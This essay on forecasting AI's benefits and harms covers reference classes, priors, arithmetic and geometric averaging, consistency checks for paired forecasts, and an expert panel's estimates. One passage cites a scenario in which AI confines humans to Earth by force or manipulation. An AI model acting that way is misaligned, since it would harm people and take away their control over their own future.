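No invention has caused human extinction, so the raw base rate is zero however anyone draws up the list. Zero is a poor forecast, because something that has not happened in 81 cases could still happen in the 82nd. The usual remedy is to start from a prior, which is a spread of belief over the possible rates before seeing any cases. Freitas-Groff uses one called Beta(0.5, 0.5). After k events in n cases, the estimate becomes

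(k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

To estimate a rate from k events in n cases, a forecaster can use (k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1), which works as if they had already seen one extra case that was half an event. With no events in 81 cases, this gives 0.5 ÷ 82, or 0.61 percent, which matches Freitas-Groff's lowest figure. With the same data, a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely at the start, gives (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), or 1.2 percent, about twice as high.

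How inventions are counted matters even more. Freitas-Groff counted them in three ways, and his percentages imply the numbers of cases below. The last column gives the highest true rate that would still leave a 1 percent chance of seeing no extinctions, which is 1 − 0.01^(1/n), where n is the number of cases.

| Way of counting | Cases | Estimate | Rate with a 1% chance of no extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
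| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Broad categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Number implied by the share of today's emerging technologies that look threatening | about 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

All three rows use the same evidence, that nobody has gone extinct. The estimate is ten times as high in the last row as in the first only because the last row divides the same history into fewer cases. Freitas-Groff expects these estimates to be too high because they ignore everything else we know, such as how long humans have survived.

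With very few cases, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior, so it shouldn't be cited as a lesson of history. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are two cases with no extinctions, so the formula gives 0.5 ÷ 3, or 17 percent, and the uniform prior gives 25 percent.

A count of zero is more informative when people would have survived to record the event. People could not have recorded their own extinction, but they did record disasters that killed 1 percent of humanity. Steinhardt's finding that no technology has directly caused such a disaster is therefore better evidence for the harm column than the absence of extinctions. It is still limited, because weapons made some of the wars on his list deadlier. A forecaster should adjust zeros the same way in both columns, or she will compare a raw zero for harms with a benefit estimate that a prior has raised.

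### Two ways of averaging the classes

Freitas-Groff combines the classes' probabilities in two ways. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the nth root for n classes, and converts the result back to a probability. Suppose three classes give 10 percent, 1 percent and 0.01 percent. The arithmetic mean is 3.7 percent and the geometric mean is about 0.5 percent, because one tiny number lowers a product much more than a sum.

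His overall range for extinction is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03 percent (geometric) and 4 percent (arithmetic). For control of resources, the range is 5 to 60 percent, with averages of 16 to 26 percent. The 26 percent is almost certainly another slip. It is a geometric mean for the first 50 years, but his geometric mean for the whole future is 3.3 percent, even though no class in his tables gives AI a smaller share in the long run than in the first 50 years.

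The long-run figures show how much the method matters.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5.0% | 0.13% |
| Control of resources | 33% | 3.3% |

Two forecasters could average the same published classes and still disagree about whether control or extinction gets the larger figure. Taking the arithmetic mean for control and the geometric mean for extinction makes the figure for control 250 times as large as the one for extinction, while swapping the two means makes the figure for extinction larger.

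The arithmetic mean seems the better choice here. A forecaster who thinks that exactly one of three classes describes AI, but doesn't know which, should multiply each class's estimate by one third and add up the results. The geometric mean makes more sense when the numbers are noisy estimates of the same thing. Megafauna and asteroids are rival accounts of what AI is like, and a low risk from asteroids doesn't suggest that the megafauna comparison is wrong. A single zero also makes the geometric mean zero. Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next-lowest estimate, so the result depends on how small that estimate is.

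But the arithmetic mean depends heavily on the weight given to the most alarming class. If one class gives a probability of 50 percent and a forecaster assigns it a tenth of the weight, it adds five percentage points to the mean regardless of the other classes. Freitas-Groff gives most weight to the species class, then to known extinction risks, and far less to the rest. He also sensibly concludes that the classes give some reason for concern, but that only the megafauna figures point to extinction being more likely than not. This conclusion doesn't depend on any average and is more informative than a single pooled number.

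### What happened to the animals that people kept

People who argue from the arrival of humans usually mention only the species that died out. A few others, such as cattle and chickens, became far more numerous because people found them useful. Freitas-Groff's tables give only combined figures for humans and their domesticated animals, which together make up 4 percent of the mass of all animals and 0.016 percent of the mass of all living things. These figures therefore don't show how much the livestock gained. Meanwhile, wildlife populations have fallen by an average of 69 percent since 1970.

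Whether livestock belong in the benefit column depends on the outcome chosen in the first step. They did extremely well if the benefit is survival in large numbers, but a count of animals doesn't measure a good life or control over one's own future. Still, the comparison points to an easily missed outcome in which people remain numerous but no longer decide much. Freitas-Groff thinks a future in which AI confines humans to Earth by force or manipulation could be ten times as likely as extinction.

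### The agricultural revolution

Farming fed more people but probably made most of them less healthy. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) used bones and DNA from 167 prehistoric Europeans to compare each person's actual height with the height predicted from their genes. People who are short for their genes have often had poor food or illness in childhood. By this measure, early farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than earlier hunter-gatherers. When the researchers also accounted for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres and was no longer statistically significant. Height recovered gradually through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

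Other evidence supports this. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) examined 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe and found stunted growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses from several continents, though height stayed the same or increased in some regions. According to *When parental care hurts*, child mortality also seems to have risen on average, because infections spread more easily in denser settlements.

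The benefit column has an entry for the same period. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that early farmers around the central Mediterranean had smaller bodies, but they had children closer together and their populations grew. There were more people, but they were less healthy. Life before farming was also hard. *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times* estimates that at least 35 percent of children died before age ten, compared with under 1 percent in rich countries today. The Spectator's *It turns out being a hunter-gatherer wasn't so great after all* (2026) describes newly identified outbreaks of plague among ancient hunter-gatherers in Siberia.

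Today's low child mortality is an enormous benefit that would not exist without farming. But it came roughly ten thousand years after farming began, so it can't count towards a forecast with a 50-year horizon.

### The industrial revolution

The costs of industrialisation fell very unevenly. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe what happened to Britain's hand-loom weavers. When machines took over spinning in the late eighteenth century, they produced so much cheap yarn that weavers prospered for two decades, and many former spinners took up weaving. Then power looms took over weaving, and the hand-loom weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820.

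Historians disagree mainly about when living standards rose for workers as a whole. The economics site Econlib reports that most optimists think they were rising by the 1810s or 1820s, while pessimists see no marked improvement until the 1840s or 1850s. Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds that output per worker grew faster than real wages, but that labour's share of national income changed little. He warns economists to look elsewhere for a precedent for machines sharply cutting labour's share. His finding is about averages, so it is compatible with the ruin of the weavers.

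The evidence on health is also more mixed than the usual picture of factory towns suggests. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, reports that English life expectancy rose between about 1760 and 1820, while the towns were growing fast, and then stalled until the 1870s. Szreter and Mooney had estimated life expectancy in large towns at only 29 to 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, and blamed rapid growth and bad local government. Davenport replies that their figures for the 1830s come from Glasgow alone, and that deaths among small children also rose in the countryside, probably because scarlet fever became more dangerous. Szreter and Mooney contested Davenport's argument, and Davenport (2021) defended it in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*.

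*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* claims that the agricultural and industrial revolutions both harmed the vast majority of those immediately affected. This is plausible for the agricultural revolution but too strong for the industrial one. The essay also names exceptions that helped people from the start, such as vaccines and modern sanitation. A forecaster who expects AI to resemble these exceptions should say why, since vaccines and sanitation improved health directly, while AI also changes who has work and power.

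### The table with both columns

"Missing" in this table means that someone could find the figure, and "impossible" means that the question makes no sense for the class.

| Class | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Past inventions | 1.25 to 17.8% transformed the world; share that left people better off missing | No extinctions; 0.61 to 6.33% with a prior |
| A more capable species | A few domesticated species multiplied; their welfare missing | About half of megafauna species died out |
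| States and corporations | Missing | Five wars each killed at least 1% of humanity; rate per state missing |
| Known extinction risks | Impossible for asteroids and exploding stars | 0.005% in 50 years |
| AI systems to date | Missing; estimates cover only the work AI could do | Too few fatal incidents to extrapolate |
| Consumer products | Missing, though drug trials record it | 1.35% of new drugs left the market over safety |
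| Agricultural revolution | More food and more people; better health only millennia later | Shorter bodies and probably more child deaths |
| Industrial revolution | Longer lives from about 1760; better pay by some point between the 1810s and 1850s | Weavers' real wages more than halved in 14 years |

The benefit column has more gaps than the harm column, partly because Freitas-Groff set out to study catastrophe. A forecaster who fills the gaps with optimistic guesses, or treats them as zeros, will get a lopsided pair of estimates, even though the table looks balanced. Asteroids can inform an estimate of how hard it is to kill everyone, but their benefit cell is impossible, so a forecaster who relies on them for AI's harms needs another class for its benefits and cannot run the swap check on that pair.

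The horizon affects the two revolutions more than any other rows. A weaver in 1806 would belong in the harm column with a 20-year horizon, and his great-grandchildren would belong in the benefit column with a 100-year horizon. Someone who cites industrialisation as a reason to expect AI to make people rich by 2045 must therefore explain why the gains would spread faster this time. If her reason is that AI develops faster than steam power did, she should expect the losses to come faster too.

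## Six checks for a pair of forecasts

A forecaster with a full table of precedents can still base her forecast of benefits on one row and her forecast of harms on another. It may take decades to learn whether she was right, but others can check now whether the two forecasts are consistent and whether she used the same method for both.

The six checks below are a new proposal, and nobody has tested them as a set, though most of their parts are older. Some come from research on testing forecasters before anyone knows the answers, and the rest come mainly from choices Freitas-Groff had to make when he compiled base rates for superhuman AI.

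### Testing forecasts without knowing the answers

Someone who gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup must also give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If she doesn't, at least one of her forecasts is wrong, although nobody can say which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this idea to find mistakes by AI systems on questions where people don't know the right answer. GPT-4, for example, forecast that some sporting records would get worse from one year to the next.

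Even very skilled systems can fail in this way. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Yet doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.1 in 6 percent of 200,000 positions, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

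Paleka and colleagues then developed a way to measure how bad a violation is, based on arbitrage, which means making a guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices. It works in three steps.

1. Treat the forecaster's probabilities as opening prices in a betting market.
2. Let a trader change the prices. Moving a price from p to q earns the trader ln(q ÷ p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)) if it doesn't.
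3. Find the new prices that give the trader the largest profit he can be sure of. That profit is the size of the violation, and it is zero if the forecasts are coherent.

For example, a forecaster gives an event 50 percent and its opposite 60 percent. The trader moves the prices to about 45 and 55 percent and earns 0.01 whatever happens. The researchers count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Another forecaster gives 89 percent and 1 percent. Her total is also ten points away from 100, but the trader earns 0.057, more than five times as much. This way of measuring inconsistency suits forecasts of catastrophe, because the difference between 1 percent and 11 percent matters more than the difference between 50 and 60.

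Consistency correlated with accuracy much more strongly for some of the ten rules than for others. This table shows some of the rules. A correlation near 1 means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, and a negative correlation means they were less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
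| P(A and B) lies within its bounds | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| If A implies B, P(A) is no larger than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) lies within its bounds | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The top two rules did well on both sets of questions, and a paired forecast needs them most. But part of the correlation exists because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general exam correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the same accuracy scores, so consistency was only a slightly better guide to accuracy than general ability was.

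Accuracy and consistency also don't always improve together. For example, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model that became more consistent overall after training on forecasting questions, with violations falling by 15 percent. Yet its violations of the rule about an event and its opposite rose by 46 percent.

Newer systems make few simple errors. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested questions correctly, so FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* looks for subtler problems. Suppose an AI system gives an 8 percent chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7 percent chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts don't violate the laws of probability, but they imply that if Russia invades another European country, there is about an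 88 percent chance that it will invade Austria.

FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems, had a model review the forecasts of nine systems and repair such oddities. The systems that needed the least repair were generally the most accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The repairs improved all nine, although only four of the gains were statistically significant. However, the size of the repairs depends on the reviewer's judgment. If the reviewer forecasts well, it partly reflects how far each system's forecasts were from a good forecaster's, rather than how inconsistent they were with one another.

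*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) cites evidence that more coherent human forecasts tend to be more accurate. None of this research tested forecasts of transformative AI's effects, so it supports checking consistency but doesn't show how much the checks would improve the accuracy of those forecasts.

### An invented pair to check

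Suppose the first forecaster from the start of the discussion accepts that she defined her old classes by their outcomes, and chooses new classes. For benefits, she lists ten general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy as electricity did. She counts a technology as transformative if it at least doubled the typical household's income within 50 years, and finds four. For harms, she lists 100 technologies that many people feared. She counts a technology as catastrophic if it killed at least a tenth of humanity within 50 years, and finds none.

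She uses the same prior as Freitas-Groff, which adds one imaginary case and counts it as half an event. Her benefit forecast is then 4.5 ÷ 11, or 41 percent, and her harm forecast is 0.5 ÷ 101, or 0.5 percent. She concludes that the benefit is 83 times as likely as the harm.

### Check 1: the same horizon, size and rule for crediting AI

Before looking at any precedents, the forecaster should write down the period, how large each outcome must be, and what counts as AI having caused it. The period and the test for causation should be the same for both outcomes.

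She would fail this check if she forecast the benefit over 50 years and the catastrophe over only ten. At a constant yearly risk, a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe over 50 years is about 0.1 percent over ten. Her ratio would rise from 83 to about 410 solely because she had shortened the period for the catastrophe.

People easily overlook a forecast's time horizon. Collins reports that ordinary forecasters gave about the same probability for an event in the next six months as in the next twelve, but better forecasters did not. The problem also appears in Freitas-Groff's tables, where the average chance that a major invention transforms the world is 15 percent within ten years and 13.7 percent within 50. The second figure could not be lower if both described the same inventions, because anything that happens within ten years also happens within 50.

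The crediting rule can matter even more. Freitas-Groff fitted one type of curve to records of AI incidents to estimate the chance that a critical incident would kill eight billion people. Counting only deaths that AI directly caused, he got about 1 in 200 million. Including indirect deaths raised the estimate to 1 in 3 million, and including people whom AI had helped to repress raised it to 1 in 76,000. He warns that the curves fit badly, so none of these is a usable forecast, but they show how much the estimate depends on the definition. Forecasters must therefore use the same rule for benefits and harms. If they credit AI with every drug whose inventors used it, they must also count every attack whose planners used it.

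Size is the hardest part to match, because income and deaths have no common unit. The closest counterpart to a doubling of the typical household's income is a halving of it, so she could forecast that in addition to the catastrophe.

A forecaster can use different horizons if one outcome takes longer, as a cure does when it needs years of trials. She should then give both forecasts for both dates, so readers can see how much the choice of date matters.

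### Check 2: the swap check

In the swap check, the forecaster also uses each reference class for the other question. The check develops a point from Freitas-Groff's reply to the complaint about reference class tennis. He argued that even when classes give different probabilities, we can see which ones a person has to rely on to get a high or a low probability.

In the invented example, none of the ten general-purpose technologies caused a catastrophe, and five of the 100 feared technologies were transformative.

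| Source of the forecasts | Benefit | Harm | Benefit ÷ harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies for both | 41% | 4.5% | 9 |
| Feared technologies for both | 5.4% | 0.5% | 11 |
| Her pair | 41% | 0.5% | 83 |
| The opposite pair | 5.4% | 4.5% | 1.2 |

Within either class, the benefit is about ten times as likely as the harm. Her ratio of 83 comes from dividing the higher probability of benefit by the lower probability of harm. A pessimist with the same two lists could use the lower probability of benefit and the higher probability of harm, and conclude that the two outcomes are almost equally likely. Both would fail the check unless they could explain why they used a different class for each question.

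The swap check also discourages padding. If she added 900 harmless gadgets to the list of feared technologies, her harm forecast would fall to 0.05 percent. But if none of the gadgets was transformative, the benefit forecast from the same list would also fall, to about 0.5 percent, and anyone who ran the check would notice.

As before, the forecaster can justify using two classes by pointing to a step that one outcome needs and the other doesn't. She may also skip a swap that makes no sense, as with asteroids, but then she needs another way to check that pair.

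### Check 3: the same capability assumption

The forecaster should write down her probability that AI gains the ability that both outcomes require, and use it in both forecasts. This check is based on the rules about implied events and conditional probabilities in the table from Paleka and colleagues.

All ten general-purpose technologies worked, but suppose only 30 of the 100 feared technologies did. Leaving out the 70 that didn't work raises the harm forecast to 0.5 ÷ 31, or 1.6 percent.

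If she thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of reaching the required ability, the benefit becomes 0.8 × 41, or 33 percent, and the harm 0.8 × 1.6, or 1.3 percent. The ratio of benefit to harm falls from 83 to 25, and the remaining gap still needs an explanation.

The excuses given earlier are that the outcomes may need different levels of ability or have different dates, and that some harms happen because AI falls short of expectations.

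### Check 4: probabilities that can hold together

The simplest way to check whether two forecasts fit together is to ask for the probability of each of the four combinations of outcomes. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asked AI systems to do this for pairs of ordinary questions, and they did significantly worse than on single questions. The study estimated how well people would have done by assuming the two events were independent, rather than asking people for the combinations. That would be a bad assumption for AI's benefits and harms, because both may need the same capability.

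The forecaster might answer as follows.

| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.1% | 40.9% |
| No benefit | 0.4% | 58.6% |

The rows and columns add up to her original forecasts, so she passes. She would fail if she gave "neither" a probability of 50 percent when asked about it separately. A bettor could then buy three tickets that each pay £1, at 41p for the benefit, 0.5p for the harm and 50p for neither. They would cost him 91.5p in total, and at least one would pay out.

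She should also check what her numbers imply, as in the Austria example. Her table implies that after one catastrophe in five, the typical surviving household would still be twice as rich. If she finds that absurd, she should change the table even though it adds up.

Small discrepancies are excusable because they can come from rounding or from a change of mind between two sittings. Larger ones need correcting, but you can't tell from the arithmetic which number to change. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks a candidate has a 40 percent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least five. Changing both to 45 percent makes them consistent. If the true probabilities are 50 and 40 percent, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40 and 30 percent, the first forecast was right and the change makes it wrong.

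In their tests, moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8 percent. Also using the reasoning behind each forecast improved it by more than three times as much. The forecaster should therefore reread her reasons before she changes a number.

It may also help to give the forecaster the base rates directly. Andrews and Sarkar found that a language model became more coherent when they showed it how often past stock returns had landed in each range, and much less coherent when they told it to count the returns itself and then adjust. They tested only one model on one kind of question, but the result is a reason to complete the table of precedents before asking for any probabilities.

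### Check 5: the same treatment of zeros, averages and adjustments

A forecaster should make the same technical choices for both outcomes when she turns case counts into probabilities. In the example, using a prior for the benefit but the raw frequency of zero for the harm would make the benefit look infinitely more likely than the harm.

A forecaster can also cheat through her choice of average. Even if she accepts the swap check and gives both classes equal weight, she can choose between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of the odds, both of which Freitas-Groff reports.

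| Method | Benefit | Harm | Benefit ÷ harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic for both | 23% | 2.5% | 9 |
| Geometric for both | 17% | 1.5% | 11 |
| Arithmetic for benefit, geometric for harm | 23% | 1.5% | 15 |
| Geometric for benefit, arithmetic for harm | 17% | 2.5% | 7 |

Mixing the methods more than doubles the range of ratios she can reach, and few readers would notice.

A forecaster who adjusts one forecast for what makes AI different should check whether the other needs adjusting for the same reason. For his class of intelligent species, Freitas-Groff assumed that superhuman AI would act faster than humans did, so he measured time partly in years and partly in computation. A forecaster who speeds up the harms for this reason should speed up the benefits too, since a faster AI would also do useful work sooner. If she halves the risk because companies will test their systems carefully,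 she should also ask how much the testing will delay the products.

A forecaster can adjust only one of the two forecasts if the reason for the adjustment affects only one outcome. For example, a new vaccine against engineered viruses would lower the risk of an attack without making AI less useful to businesses.

### Check 6: membership rules before outcomes

The forecaster should write the rule for including cases before she looks up their outcomes, or let someone else write it. Freitas-Groff's two sets of inventions showed why this matters.

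The invented benefit class fails this check, because people call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread. Suppose a colleague instead lists every technology that leading engineers of the time expected to spread through the whole economy. She finds 40, including the same four transformative ones. The benefit forecast drops from 41 percent to 4.5 ÷ 41, or 11 percent, and its ratio to the original harm forecast drops from 83 to 22.

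Paleka and colleagues faced a similar problem when they wrote forecasting questions from news articles. Journalists mostly write about things that happened, so most of the answers would have been yes. The researchers had a language model change the people, places or other details to produce similar questions about things that might not have happened.

Someone else should also check whether the cases fit the rule. Yuan and colleagues did this for related questions that a language model had written, reviewing 50 approved sets of each type and finding no mistakes. If 5.8 percent of sets had contained mistakes, the chance of finding none in 50 would have been 5 percent (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate was probably lower. Two people who disagree about AI could review 50 technologies from a list in the same way.

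Nobody can write a rule for famous cases, such as electricity, without already knowing how they turned out. For these cases, the forecaster can ask someone with the opposite view to write a second rule, then report the results of both.

### What is wrong with the example

The 4.5 percent from the swap check comes almost entirely from the prior, so a pessimist would be wrong to quote it as the real risk of catastrophe. With no cases, the formula gives 50 percent. Ten cases without a catastrophe reduce the estimate to one-eleventh of that, or 4.5 percent. A prior of 1 percent with the same weight would give 0.09 percent after the same ten cases.

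The 0.5 percent forecast has the same weakness. Neither class contains a catastrophe, so the two harm forecasts differ by a factor of nine only because one class has about ten times as many cases as the other.

Even the agreement between the ratios of 9 and 11 means little. When a class has k transformative members and no catastrophes, the ratio is (k + 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 2k + 1, however many technologies the class contains, so classes with four and five transformative members give similar ratios. With a uniform prior, those ratios would be 5 and 6, and the mixed ratio would be about 42. The example doesn't show that benefits are ten times as likely as harms.

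The swap check does show that the forecaster's low risk estimate depends on how many feared technologies she lists. She now has to ask whether all 100 are evidence about AI. Many could not have killed a tenth of humanity whatever people did with them, so they don't belong on the list any more than the 900 gadgets do.

She would learn more by also forecasting a smaller harm that has happened before. Suppose three of the ten general-purpose technologies and six of the 100 feared ones each killed at least a million people. The formula gives 32 percent and 6.4 percent, close to the raw rates of 30 and 6 percent, so the prior hardly matters. The two estimates still differ, but now because the harm was more common in one class than in the other. She would then need to argue for how often harms of that size grow into catastrophes, because she can't learn that by counting past cases.

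### How to pass every check and still be wrong

A forecaster can pass some consistency checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50 percent to every question satisfies several of their rules, including the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 percent.

A more serious problem is that very different forecasts can pass all six checks. Suppose one forecaster uses only the general-purpose technologies and gets 41 percent for the benefit and 4.5 percent for the harm, while another uses only the feared technologies and gets 5.4 percent and 0.5 percent. Both can pass if they write fair membership rules and state their capability assumptions. Their forecasts differ by a factor of more than seven for the benefit and nine for the harm, so at least one of them must be far from the truth.

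Forecasts of AI's benefits and harms can pass every check and still be wrong, because a single wrong assumption about capabilities can distort them all. Someone who underestimated AI as badly as the superforecasters did in 2022 could have lowered every benefit and harm in the same proportion and still passed. FutureSearch argues that it is hard to be consistent and wrong when each forecast is reasonable by itself, because all the errors must then fit one coherent but false picture of the world. That is plausible for hundreds of questions about unrelated events, but not for forecasts that all depend on AI's capabilities.

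When Andrews and Sarkar asked a model 14 related questions in separate sessions, its answers were incoherent, but when they asked all 14 at once, the incoherence almost disappeared. A forecaster who sees the six checks first can similarly adjust her numbers until they pass, without thinking harder about AI. It is better to ask her for the benefit and harm forecasts on different days, before showing her the checks, and to publish the original answers along with the corrected ones.

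An opponent makes the checks harder to game. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an opponent choose tests that the forecaster is likely to fail. In the chess experiment by Fluri and colleagues, a program that searched for inconsistencies found up to nine times as many as random testing did. For a paired forecast, someone with the opposite view of AI could pick the classes for the swap check and write the second membership rule.

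The excuses are the easiest part to abuse, because an inventive forecaster can find a causal difference to justify almost any choice. Readers should therefore note whether each excuse makes AI look better or worse. If both were equally likely, six independent excuses would all favour the same side only one time in 32. Real excuses are rarely independent, and a forecaster may have good reasons that all favour one side. But when every excuse favours the same side, readers should examine each one more closely before accepting the pair.

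## Checking a panel that forecast both benefits and harms

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. It asked them about major risks from AI in the ninth survey, or wave, and about benefits in the tenth. Wave 10 opened on June 16, 2026, six days after Wave 9 closed, so the panel made both sets of forecasts at nearly the same time.

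According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel has 339 experts, of whom 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also take part. Most questions are about outcomes that people can look up later, such as the cybercrime losses the FBI reports for a given year. Forecasters explain their reasoning in writing.

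For many questions, forecasters have to assume a level of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A moderate scenario lies between them. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

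This design largely satisfies the third check, because all the panelists assume the same capability when forecasting benefits and harms. In the earlier notation, they estimate P(B given C) and P(H given C) directly.

But the scenarios only fix what AI can do in 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers Wave 8, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert thinks it is as likely to happen by 2050 as later. A world with slow progress until 2030 may therefore still have very powerful AI later in the century. For 2100, comparing the slow and rapid scenarios mostly shows the effect of powerful AI arriving sooner.

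### What the panel expects to go wrong

In Wave 9, a catastrophe was an event that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table shows the median expert's probability that AI causes one. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the last comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which reports the experts' answers without mentioning a scenario.

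| Assumed progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk from slow to rapid progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk increases more than twelvefold.

The panel thinks smaller disasters are much more likely. Its members estimated the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among members of the public. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

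A catastrophe would also count as one of these smaller events, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The experts' medians are consistent with this, at 2 percent for a catastrophe and 62 percent for a smaller event. Dividing the first by the second, the medians imply about a 3 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 if it causes at least one disaster of the smaller size by then.

Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

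The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, China and Russia, and the median expert and median superforecaster both expect the number to stay about the same when they aren't asked to assume a particular pace of AI progress. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight will also be authoritarian by then.

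### What the panel expects to go right

In 2023, about 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS or malaria. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters and the public also expect fewer deaths if progress is rapid than if it is slow, but the difference is smaller.

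The median expert expects US life expectancy, now 79 years, to reach 85 by 2100 with slow AI progress and 95 with rapid progress, in which AI can outdo the best humans by 2030. Even the rapid-progress forecast implies a gain of only 16 years between 2023 and 2100, compared with about 13 years over the previous 77 years. The forecast may be right, because rich countries have already prevented most deaths in childhood, which added many years of life per person saved.

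Advanced economies have grown by about 2 percent a year for two decades. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects them to grow 5 percent in 2050. For emerging and developing economies, which grew 4.4 percent in 2025, the forecast is only about 6 percent. Some forecasters thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

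The panel also estimated how much an average American chatbot user would have to be paid to give up AI for a month. Experts and superforecasters put this at about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users accounts for much of the average.

Despite all this, forecasters expect people to be hardly any happier. When pollsters ask people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the average is 5.44. Most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast they assumed AI would improve.

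### Horizons, sizes and credit

Both waves included questions about many of the same dates, so we can compare forecasts with similar horizons. The forecasts below assume rapid progress and are expert medians, except the one for life satisfaction, which also assumes rapid progress but is a range covering most groups.

| Date | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 or 2031 | $70 billion of reported US cybercrime | AI worth $1,500 a month to the average user |
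| 2040 | 25% chance that two or more large democracies turn authoritarian | Life satisfaction of about 5.5 to 5.6 |
| 2050 | 5% chance of an AI catastrophe | 500,000 deaths from three diseases; 5% growth in rich countries |
| 2100 | 10% chance of an AI catastrophe | US life expectancy of 95 |

The harms and benefits that the panel forecast differ greatly in size. A catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people at today's population, about 700 times as many as the 1.15 million whom rapid progress would save from the three diseases in 2050. The panel also gave probabilities for the catastrophe but mostly forecast levels for the benefits, and a 5 percent chance of disaster can't be compared with a 5 percent growth rate.

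The panel did forecast one benefit as a probability. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a one in ten chance that advanced economies will grow by at least 10 percent in 2050. This is the closest match to the 5 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2050, because both are extreme outcomes with the same date, scenario and group of experts. By these figures, the extreme benefit is twice as likely as the extreme harm, whereas the ratio was 83 for the invented forecaster in the last section.

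The questions also credit AI differently for harms and benefits. A catastrophe counts only if AI directly causes it. The benefit questions ask for total deaths from the three diseases, regardless of what prevents other deaths, so AI's contribution is the difference in deaths between scenarios. That difference includes indirect effects, such as AI making poor countries richer.

We can also roughly apply the benefit rule to the catastrophe. With rapid progress, the median expert gives a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. With slow progress, the median expert attributes about 30 percent of the total risk to AI. If that share is 2 percentage points, the total is about 7 percent. Rapid progress therefore adds about 8 points to both the total risk and the risk that AI directly causes, so changing the rule makes little difference here.

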